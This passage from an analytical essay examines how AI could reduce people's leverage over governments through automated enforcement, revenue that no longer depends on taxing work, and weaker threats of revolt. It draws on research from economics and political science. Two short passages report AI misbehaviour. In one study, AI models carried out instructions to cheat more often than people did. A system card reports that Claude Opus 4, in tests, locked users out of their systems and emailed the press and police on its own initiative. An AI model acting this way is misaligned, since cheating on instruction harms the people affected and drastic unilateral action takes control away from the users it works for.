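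No government has yet used an automated army against a mass uprising, so the effect of automation on defection is a guess. AI is closer to replacing people in surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants for a population of 16 million. AI that listens to calls and reads messages could do much of that work with a small staff. The East German case is also a reason not to overrate refusal, because most of these employees and informants did what the state asked for decades.

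### Officials who use their judgment

Most refusal in government is undramatic. A caseworker overlooks a late form, or a police officer lets a driver off with a warning. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what would happen if such decisions were made by AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults in a wide range of mental work. Good administration would then seem to require giving most official tasks to AI, because it would be cheaper, faster and more consistent.

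One danger Bullock and colleagues see is "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offense. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't apply them strictly. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly ignore it. Bullock and colleagues add that strict enforcement might expose bad laws and lead to their repeal.

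Bullock and colleagues worry more that control would become centralized. They expect AI to speed up a shift toward agencies with few or no frontline officials, where decisions follow from how someone set up the system. Unless governments deliberately distribute control of these systems, very few people would make the decisions, which they call "incompatible with the institutional features that support free societies".

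Software can be flexible. The American tax agency's automated audits single out people who claim a credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Bullock and colleagues think that better AI could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. That would preserve the benefits of discretion in individual cases, but not its role as a check on the government. Whoever controls the software can make it stricter for everyone overnight, without having to persuade or replace a thousand caseworkers one by one.

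Officials' refusal can also do great harm. For decades, registrars in the American South kept Black citizens off the voting rolls in defiance of the Constitution. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal government sent examiners to register voters directly. By the end of that year, a quarter of a million more Black Americans had registered, a third of them through the examiners, according to the US National Archives. Obedient software would have registered Black citizens sooner, but it would also have applied the literacy tests that Southern states had used to exclude them if the people in charge had told it to.

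### Does AI refuse less than people?

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people and AI respond to instructions to cheat. In their main task, someone sees a die roll and reports the result for one cent per point, so reporting a six every time pays best. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would do the reporting. They gave these instructions to 975 other people, who were paid to comply, and to four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

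When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, though it cost them money. In a second experiment, people reported their earnings and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the models carried out roughly 60 to 95%.

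Delegating also made people more willing to cheat. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. A leader can also give vague goals to people, but the study did not test whether this has the same effect.

The researchers then tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. Most made the models less likely to cheat but usually did not stop the cheating entirely. A flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. But a user who wants a dishonest result has no reason to add the ban and, in most settings, could remove it. In a supplementary study, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

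These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems now in use. The human figures may also overstate how often people refuse, because the participants were strangers following written instructions for small payments, with no superior in the room. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment at Yale, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level.

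Even if AI systems refused orders as often as people do, the consequences would differ. Suppose an order needs 800 of 1,000 soldiers to carry it out, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 700 will obey, so the order almost certainly fails. Now suppose 1,000 machines run the same AI system, which has a 30% chance of refusing this kind of order. Either all of them obey or none do, so the order has a 70% chance of succeeding. The commander can also test the order in private and reword it until the system complies, which would be risky with soldiers.

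### Who controls an AI's refusals

AI can also be built to refuse orders, perhaps more reliably than people do, and it can even leak information. Anthropic reported in its 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 that, in tests where users appeared to be committing serious crimes and the instructions encouraged bold action, the model sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed the press and the police. If every copy of such a system refused to fire on protesters, a commander could not find a more willing one. But the company that trains the system decides what it refuses, so a check once spread among thousands of soldiers and officials would belong to a few executives and engineers. To remove that check, the government would need to pressure, replace or take over only that company.

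The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case so far, although it concerned the company's contract terms rather than a model's refusal of an order. The military began using Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. In early March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove them within 180 days.

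The Pentagon kept using Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it, which Anthropic called contradictory in court. The 180 days suggest that Anthropic had some leverage, since the military could not replace Claude immediately. But the military had agreements with eight other suppliers less than two months after the order. Competition makes this kind of refusal hard to sustain. If eight companies each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently, the chance that all eight would refuse is 17%.

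Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under another law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but barred it from punishing Anthropic for its refusal and its public criticism, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the other designation, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had ample grounds to treat Claude as a security risk. At the hearing in May, judges had worried that the model was unpredictable. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. By that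 reasoning, an AI's capacity to refuse can be grounds for excluding it.

The Pentagon's position can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's executives. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. The weak point is the word "lawful", because a government has a good deal of influence over what counts as lawful, and the refusals that matter most may come when it is abusing that influence.

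On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had overturned panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A win for Anthropic would make it safer for AI companies to refuse the government, but the Pentagon could still buy from a company that doesn't refuse.

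## Governments that no longer depend on taxing work

A government that could carry out its orders without people's help might still need their money. Rulers have often had to give taxpayers something in return for paying, and some political scientists think parliaments grew out of these deals. If AI does the work, tax revenue will come from whoever owns the AI, and most people will have less to bargain with.

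### Influence in exchange for taxes

Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government in need of revenue may let taxpayers influence policy so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers may get more from this deal when they can easily move their wealth. Suppose a king demands £30 each from a farmer and a merchant. The farmer can't hide his field, so he pays even if he opposes the king's wars. The merchant can send four-fifths of his goods through a foreign port, leaving the king with £6. To avoid losing the other £24, the king has a reason to consult the merchant before starting a war. Bates and Lien think this also helps explain the limits of democracy, because particular groups of property owners can gain control over policy.

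Collecting taxes also costs money, as the political scientist Margaret Levi points out. A ruler who has to send an inspector to every door spends much of the revenue on inspectors. Collection is cheaper when most people pay without being chased, which Levi calls "quasi-voluntary compliance". They pay partly because they think the government keeps its promises and other people are paying too, although they know it can punish them if they don't. The Johan Skytte Prize committee, summarizing Levi's work, writes that rulers who lack this consent have to watch people or buy them off, and are still never secure. AI that checked every bank transfer would make it cheaper for governments to collect taxes without consent, even while people still had wages to tax.

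*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the English Parliament offered the Crown money in return for limits on royal power, such as an end to new monopolies. The Crown was short of money. In 1617 it took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. The Stuart kings still refused, and instead sold land and titles, forced people to lend to them, and raised customs duties without Parliament's consent. In the 1630s the extra duties almost balanced the budget, which made it possible to rule without calling Parliament.

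After the revolution of 1688, only Parliament could approve new taxes, and it could check how the Crown spent the money. In return, it gave King William enough to fight a major war against France. Lenders now trusted the government to repay them, and within nine years it was borrowing more than ten times as much as before.

Money was only one cause of this settlement. Parliament's side had also removed two kings, and North and Weingast think the first uprising would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army. The settlement also favored the wealthy, whom Parliament represented. Most English people could not vote, though many of them paid taxes.

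The same article describes an older case that is closer to what people fear from AI. Medieval kings usually repaid their debts, but several turned on their lenders when a richer source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

A modern employee can't withhold taxes as easily as a merchant could, because her employer usually deducts them from her pay. She can still work less, work off the books or emigrate. In a democracy she can also vote, whether or not she pays any tax.

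### How much revenue comes from work

In the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, social security contributions brought in an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Taxes on goods and services raised about 31%, and taxes on company profits raised 12%.

Some income tax comes from pensions, investments and self-employment. The OECD (2025) broke down income tax by source for 29 countries. Employees' pay accounted for 60 to 80% of it in 15 of them and for more in nine others. If 60 to 80% is typical and all social contributions count as taxes on work, employees' work supplies about 40 to 45% of tax revenue in an average OECD country. This estimate excludes the taxes workers pay when they spend their wages.

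Taxes on labor made up 51.5% of revenue in the European Union in 2024, slightly more than the year before (European Commission, 2026). In the United States, individual income taxes raised 39.9% of revenue in 2023 and social insurance taxes 24%, while corporate income taxes raised only 8.3%, according to the Tax Foundation's *US Tax Revenue by Tax Type*.

Governments have not started to move away from taxing work. The OECD (2026) found that taxes on a single worker with average pay, as a share of the cost of employing them, rose in 24 of its 38 member countries in 2025. Poorer countries depend much less on taxing work. Low-income countries collect about 13% of GDP in tax, over half of it from taxes on goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

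### Why a ruler pays for schools

Drago and Laine claim that a state would stop paying for schools if it no longer needed educated taxpayers. That depends on what schooling costs and how much it adds to earnings. Suppose schooling costs the government $10,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime taxable earnings by $40,000, valued in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $12,000, a gain of $2,000. If AI halves the rise in earnings, the government gets back only $6,000, a loss of $4,000, so a ruler who cares only about revenue would stop paying.

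| Case | Cost of schooling | Rise in earnings | Extra tax at 30% | Ruler's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 | +$30,000 |
| AI halves the rise in earnings | $10,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 | +$10,000 |
| AI also halves the cost | $5,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 | +$15,000 |

The ruler stops funding schooling long before it stops being worthwhile. To recover the $10,000 cost through taxes, he needs schooling to raise earnings by at least $33,333, so a one-sixth drop in the earnings gain is enough to make him stop. In the second row, schooling still produces twice what it costs. A family with savings would gain $4,000 after tax by paying the fees itself, but a family without savings might not be able to. The last row adds cheap AI tutors, and the ruler funds schools again even though education is worth less to him than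 before.

Governments also have reasons to teach children besides taxing their future wages. Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that many undemocratic states built primary schools to make children obedient. Saudi Arabia doesn't charge its citizens income tax on their wages, but it still runs free schools and universities. A state that stopped taxing work might therefore keep its schools open but change what they teach.

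### What oil states show about the theory

Saudi Arabia is a rentier state, meaning that its government gets most of its income from sources, such as oil, that don't depend on its people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that AI could put other states in the same situation. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has greatly raised living standards. Saudi citizens are more like the truck driver who lives on a foundation's grant. Many are comfortable, but they can't vote out the king, who decides how to spend the money.

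The best-known statistical case that oil weakens democracy is political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending give people less reason to demand a say in government, that oil money also pays for security forces, and that growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialized jobs that help people organize.

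Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because something in a country's history might explain both its dictatorship and its failure to develop industries other than oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that when a country came to rely more on oil and minerals, it did not tend to become less democratic or to get stuck partway to democracy.

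Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that this may be true for the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of their oil industries. They find that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In 2017, Lall reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, using statistical estimates to fill in missing figures, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. Lall also cites Kristopher Ramsay, who reached a similar result using another method to separate cause from effect.

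The evidence since 1980 therefore supports the theory mainly for dictatorships that might otherwise have become democracies. It offers much weaker support for the claim that a new source of income would destroy an established democracy. The dispute also suggests that it matters who receives the income. If oil harmed democracy only after governments took the profits from foreign companies, AI profits that stay with private firms may not free rulers from depending on taxpayers in the same way.

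Norway is the usual example of a country whose institutions were in place before it found oil. It adopted a constitution in 1814 and had given nearly all adults the vote by 1913, decades before a large oil field was discovered in 1969. It takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, but Norwegians have also kept paying for their government through taxes on wages and a 25% VAT on most purchases.

Kuwait's experience fits revenue bargaining unusually well. Before oil, its rulers depended on pearl merchants. Around 1910 several of the richest merchants moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes, and the ruler withdrew the taxes to get them back. In 1938 merchants pressed a later ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the merchants then gave up their political role in return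 for a share of the wealth. But some of the older tradition survived. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most years since 1963, and it was the strongest in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

Early institutions seem to help, but other cases show that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana alongside Norway as a success. Botswana discovered its main diamond deposits in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections since. In 2024 its voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. Venezuela lost its democracy after Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, even though it had held competitive elections for four decades.

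### Do people who pay taxes demand more?

The theory assumes that people make more demands of a government when it taxes them. Jonathan Weigel tested this in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), using a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Collectors went door to door in neighborhoods chosen at random from 356. For most residents, this was the first time the state had asked them to pay a formal tax. In the neighborhoods the collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the others.

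Weigel then measured whether people attended town hall meetings with the government or submitted evaluations of its work. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in time and money. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Only about one in nine owners paid, so being asked to pay may have mattered as much as paying. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods also came to see the government as more capable and less corrupt, so some may have taken part because they thought the government could now do something for them.

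For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler surveyed more than 1,800 people in a district of Central Java, Indonesia, and randomly varied whether they thought of local government money as coming from taxes or from a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and act against its leaders. But when Paler gave people information about how the government spent its money, those in the windfall group became about as willing to act as those in the tax group. Citizens might therefore still make demands of a government that relied on AI revenue if they could see how it spent the money.

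Research in Ghana and Uganda gives less support to the idea that people demand more accountability for taxes than for other public money. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues found that people there demanded as much accountability for money from oil and foreign aid as for taxes (*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, 2019). In *Owning It* (2022), de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue that people demand accountability when they feel that the money belongs to them. Paying tax can create this feeling, but people can also feel that their country's oil belongs to them. They may be less likely to feel this way about the profits of an AI company, particularly a foreign one.

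These experiments test what people ask of their government, but not how the government responds. A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes can ignore their demands, even when many of them attend public meetings. The experiments also don't test what happens when a state stops taxing people who have paid for decades and are used to complaining about how it spends their money.

### When income moves from work to AI

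At first, automation could leave governments short of money instead of freeing them from taxpayers. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%. If 5% of national income moves from wages to profits, it loses revenue worth 1% of national income. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, build this effect into a model of the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for services such as schools and hospitals. Their budget formula is

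b = s_E − τ_L s_L − τ_K(1 − s_L) − τ_C(1 − s_E) − r

The deficit before interest payments, b, is public-service spending, s_E, minus revenue from taxes on labor, capital and private consumption at rates τ_L, τ_K and τ_C. The labor share is s_L, and r combines other taxes, transfers and spending. All amounts are shares of the economy's output.

In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. People want public services to grow by 11.3%, which would raise the deficit by nearly 1% of output. Tax revenue increases, but more slowly than output. If services don't grow at all, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output. Governments could expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit.

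This scenario involves only a small amount of automation, and the model assumes that everyone still has a job. Trelysa Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, considers even the concern about the tax base overstated and advises against changing taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink. The rising share of labor taxes in Europe shows no sign of such a change so far. If Bastani and colleagues are right, though, governments would for a time need their remaining taxpayers more, as the Stuart kings did.

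Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what happens if machines eventually do almost all valuable work. They show that the most a government can raise by taxing wages, as a share of output, falls toward zero as capital's share of income, α, approaches one. The limit, as Irwin and colleagues quote it, is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

ε measures how much more people work when they keep more of their pay. The formula follows from two assumptions: labor is proportional to (1 − t)^ε, where t is the tax rate, and output is proportional to labor^(1 − α). Workers receive a share 1 − α of output, so revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue is highest when t = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by workers' share gives the limit. The table uses ε = 0.5.

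| Capital's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue from wages, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

These are theoretical maximums, far above what governments collect. A small share of a huge economy can also be a lot of money. In the earlier example, AI made the economy about 16 times as large and cut the labor share to 6%. The maximum revenue from wages would then fall to 6% of output but double in dollars. The government could collect more from workers than ever and still manage easily without their taxes.

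Korinek and Lockwood discuss token taxes and public funds, but their main replacement for taxes on work is a tax on consumption, which reaches people who spend their wealth as well as those who spend their wages. This tax could keep the government solvent without restoring most people's leverage. Suppose the government pays someone $50,000 a year and adds a 20% tax to everything she buys. If she spends it all, the government gets about $8,300 back. If she refused to spend, the government would lose that $8,300, but if it stopped paying her, it would save about $41,700 overall. The net revenue comes from people who spend income from capital. Governments already recover some of what they pay out through income tax. The OECD finds that 29.6% of Italy's income tax comes from pensions and social benefits, many of them paid by the state.

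In a later stage, AI systems might use most of the economy's resources to build more AI, so that even human consumption became a small tax base. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but slow the growth of the tax base. The calculation assumes that the government wants to benefit people and can collect the tax, but people without bargaining power could not be sure of that.

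### AI companies as the main taxpayers

If most revenue came from AI companies, Bates and Lien's argument implies that governments would defer to those companies. Oil companies have less leverage because they can't move an oil field, and many governments seized their fields in the 1970s. An AI company, however, can run its models in another country's data centers. It can also transfer ownership of its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country, as Irwin and colleagues point out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that about a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to taxes, and that when an AI agent does the job instead, the same value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less.

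Ireland has already experienced something like this with technology and drug companies. In 2023, ten corporate groups paid about half of its corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court, and lost in 2024. Ireland had good reason to fear that other companies would reconsider staying if it collected the tax willingly.

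Private ownership also means that AI income doesn't automatically go to the ruler, unlike income from state-owned oil. This could protect people if firms used their influence to defend courts and property rights, as Parliament's wealthy supporters did. But merchants needed workers and customers, while a firm selling AI to other firms and the state might care very little about schools. If the government nationalized the firm, it would no longer face pressure from the firm's owners, but it would then collect the income directly, as an oil state does.

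AI may also lower prices, which helps people without going through the government's budget. Oil exports, by contrast, can hurt other industries by pushing up the exchange rate and making their products harder to sell abroad, one of the problems van der Ploeg discusses. A family that could get legal advice and tutoring for almost nothing would depend less on public services. But it would still be unable to stop the government from taking its house if the government no longer needed its taxes and the courts allowed the seizure.

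AI companies' leverage would depend on how many of them there were and on what else the government could tax. A government could afford to lose one of 50 companies that each paid 1% of its revenue, but not one of two that each paid 25%. Land and radio spectrum can't move abroad, and Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on the income from such fixed assets become more valuable as wages shrink. Taxing AI services where customers use them would also make it harder for companies to avoid tax by moving. Governments can pressure companies in other ways too, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed. All of these would make a government less dependent on AI companies without making it depend on ordinary people's work again.

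## Revolt, mass armies and the vote

A government that needs neither its people's work nor their taxes may still have reason to fear them. People without votes have often pressured rulers by rioting, and from the nineteenth century many states also needed them as soldiers. Economists and political scientists have used both facts to explain why elites extended the vote to everyone else.

### Why a frightened elite shares the vote

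In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled most Western parliaments extended the vote to poorer people, even though they expected those voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that these men extended the vote because people on the verge of revolt would not have believed any lesser promise.

Suppose four-fifths of a country's people earn $10,000 a year each, and the rest, who hold power, earn $40,000 each. Average income is $16,000. If the poor could vote, they would choose the highest tax that people can't dodge, which in this example is two-thirds of income, and share the revenue equally. A poor person would then have $14,000 a year and a rich one $24,000. In a revolution, the poor would seize all the income but destroy 40% of it, leaving them with $12,000 each. They would therefore prefer a revolution to no change, but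 would prefer the vote to either.

The poor usually can't revolt, because they are badly organized or the army is too strong. Occasionally they can, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump. In such a year the elite could set the same high tax, hand over the money and keep power. But the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. If q is the chance that the poor can threaten revolt in any given year, they can expect the money this year and then in only a fraction q of later years.

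Let y be a poor person's income without redistribution, T the extra money from it, r the income after a revolution, and δ the value today of a dollar received next year. Payments under threat are enough to prevent a revolution if

y + T(1 − δ + δq) ≥ r

The left side is a poor person's average yearly income, with later years counting for less. If δ is 0.9, then 10,000 + 4,000 × (0.1 + 0.9q) has to be at least 12,000, so q must be at least 44%. People who can threaten revolt every other year would average $12,200, so they accept the money. Those who can threaten it only one year in twenty would average $10,580, so they revolt unless they get the vote, which in the model is permanent and gives them $14,000 every year.

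### Rare threats and frequent ones

Rulers therefore give money to people who can often threaten revolt, and the vote to people who can do so only rarely. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy, although it had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because all German men over 25 could vote in national elections after 1870, though landlords controlled much of the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers.

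The result also needs care because *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amended the proposition behind it. In the example, the outcome is clear only if threats come in fewer than about 7% of years or more than 44%. Between those figures, poor people who felt sure of getting the vote at the next crisis would accept money at this one, which tempts the elite to put reform off. But if the elite always put it off, the poor would revolt.

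In 1864 Tsar Alexander II of Russia created elected district councils that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats peasants got in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares these seat numbers with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Peasants got fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent, which the model predicts but many other theories do not.

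The same study casts doubt on the model's explanation. If the model is right, unrest should do more to bring redistribution where people have no representation, because the threat of unrest is their only leverage. Dower and colleagues measured redistribution by the spread of rural schools and found the opposite. Perhaps the government didn't trust rebellious districts with power.

If the model holds, a steady loss of leverage need not bring a steady loss of rights. If automation meant that people could threaten the elite only once in a generation, rather than every year, they would stop trusting payments that the elite could cancel. The elite might then have to offer them a share of power to prevent revolt. If people could no longer threaten the elite at all, they would get neither payments nor a share of power.

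### What AI could change in the model

AI could change how much the poor would gain from a revolution. The table shows the example above, then the same example with the elite's income doubled, and finally with revolution also more destructive, for instance because the elite can defend its property with machines.

| Case | Poor person's income now | After a revolution | With the vote | What prevents a revolution |
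|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | Payments if threats come in at least 44% of years, the vote if they are rare |
| AI doubles the elite's income | $10,000 | $18,000 | $19,333 | Payments if threats come in at least 84% of years, the vote if they are rare |
| Revolution also destroys 70% of wealth | $10,000 | $9,000 | $19,333 | Nothing is needed |

Greater inequality makes revolution more attractive to the poor and harder for the elite to buy off. In the last row, the vote would be worth as much to the poor as in the second row, but they could not force the elite to grant it.

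The 2000 model leaves out repression, which Acemoglu and Robinson add in their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Suppose that a threat arises one year in twenty, as in the original example, and that crushing a revolt always works but costs each rich person a full year's income of $40,000. Averaged as before, repression costs $5,800 a year, while giving poor people the vote costs $16,000, so the elite would choose repression.

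Suppose that crushing the revolt might fail, and that the elite would lose everything if it did. The elite would prefer to grant the vote if the chance of failure were above about 23%. If AI cut the cost of repression from $40,000 to $5,000, that threshold would rise only to about 30%. Whether repression works therefore matters more than what it costs. Revolts often succeed when soldiers refuse to fire, so the obedience of automated forces could matter more than their price.

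AI could also change how much output is lost when people stop working. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that regimes change more often in recessions because both rich and poor then lose less from turmoil. Someone whose job AI has taken likewise loses no wages by joining a protest. But unrest that once closed factories may barely slow an automated economy, so the owners would lose less by letting the unrest continue.

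### Threshing machines and the reform of 1832

In England in 1830, labor-saving machines set off unrest that helped widen the vote. Farm laborers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Starting that August, laborers burned barns and haystacks, smashed machines and demanded money from farmers in more than 3,000 incidents. The unrest became known as the Swing riots because many farmers received threatening letters from a mythical "Captain Swing".

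In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Soil affected how much wheat farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots.

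Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work. They were more common where landowners had enclosed common land, which left laborers with little but their wages to live on. Having other choices seems to have made these laborers less likely to revolt, though it usually strengthens workers in bargaining.

The army put down the laborers' riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the riots alarmed people who could vote. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved an electoral reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, sought a new election to get a safer majority. Grey told Parliament that the aim of the reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

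*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) maps 2,818 riots around England's 244 constituencies. Reformers won an average of 43% of a constituency's seats in 1830 and 57% in 1831. Riots within 10 kilometers accounted for about half of this rise by the most cautious estimate, and for all of it by other methods. The riots spread along roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used travel time from there to separate the effect of riots from that of local politics. They also found that the places where riots later broke out had not been unusually favorable to reformers in 1830.

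The riots did less to persuade members of Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) finds that peaceful campaigning and members' hopes of gaining seats for their counties both played an important role in the vote of March 1831. Violence in towns also had some influence, unlike violence in the countryside.

The reform roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, by adding people who owned or rented property of some value. Farm laborers, who had frightened the elite into reform, still couldn't vote and gained nothing from it directly. People who lose work to AI could likewise alarm elites into a political bargain without being included in it.

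### Which protests bring democracy

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) presents data on who took part in movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to lead to democracy than other movements or no mass protest at all. This result held up well against other explanations. The evidence on middle-class movements was mixed. In a summary published by the Oslo research institute PRIO, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig add that peasant-led protests rarely brought democratic reform.

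Industrial workers could stop production, and they also lived close together in cities and belonged to unions. Peasants grew the food that everyone needed, but this seldom won them democracy. Being needed therefore seems to help people most when they can also organize. If AI replaced the workers in factories and offices, they would lose a place to meet and organize as well as the power to stop work.

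Many countries have become democracies without a revolt of the poor. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of the transitions between 1980 and 2000. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) concluded that in about two-thirds of democratizations since 1800, rulers lost control through their own errors, such as calling an election they expected to win, rather than choosing to share power. If AI gave rulers better advice, they might make fewer such errors.

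Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the main conflict over democracy is often between rich people. Merchants and manufacturers who grew rich under an old landed elite want a say in government so that it can't take their property. On this account, income inequality can help democracy when it reflects the rise of new wealth. AI entrepreneurs might play a similar role in a dictatorship, but they would have no obvious reason to insist on votes for everyone else.

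Elites can also gain from a larger electorate. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that having more voters makes politicians compete by providing public services instead of favors. Suppose a town with 100 voters can either spend £1,000 on a sewer worth £15 to each voter or hand out the money. A candidate can win by promising £19 each to 51 voters, so the town never builds the sewer, even though the handouts average less than £10 per voter. With 1,000 voters, the same money would give a majority only about £2 each. Candidates then do better by promising the sewer, and the original 100 voters gain on average too.

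This reason for sharing the vote depends on rich and poor needing the same services, not on anyone's labor or on fear of revolt, so AI would not remove it directly. But an elite that had its own clean water, doctors and guards would care less whether the town got a sewer.

Women's suffrage is another exception. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changing social values, because the suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines but never came close to a revolution. So even by their account, people have gained the vote without being able to overthrow the government.

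### Votes for soldiers

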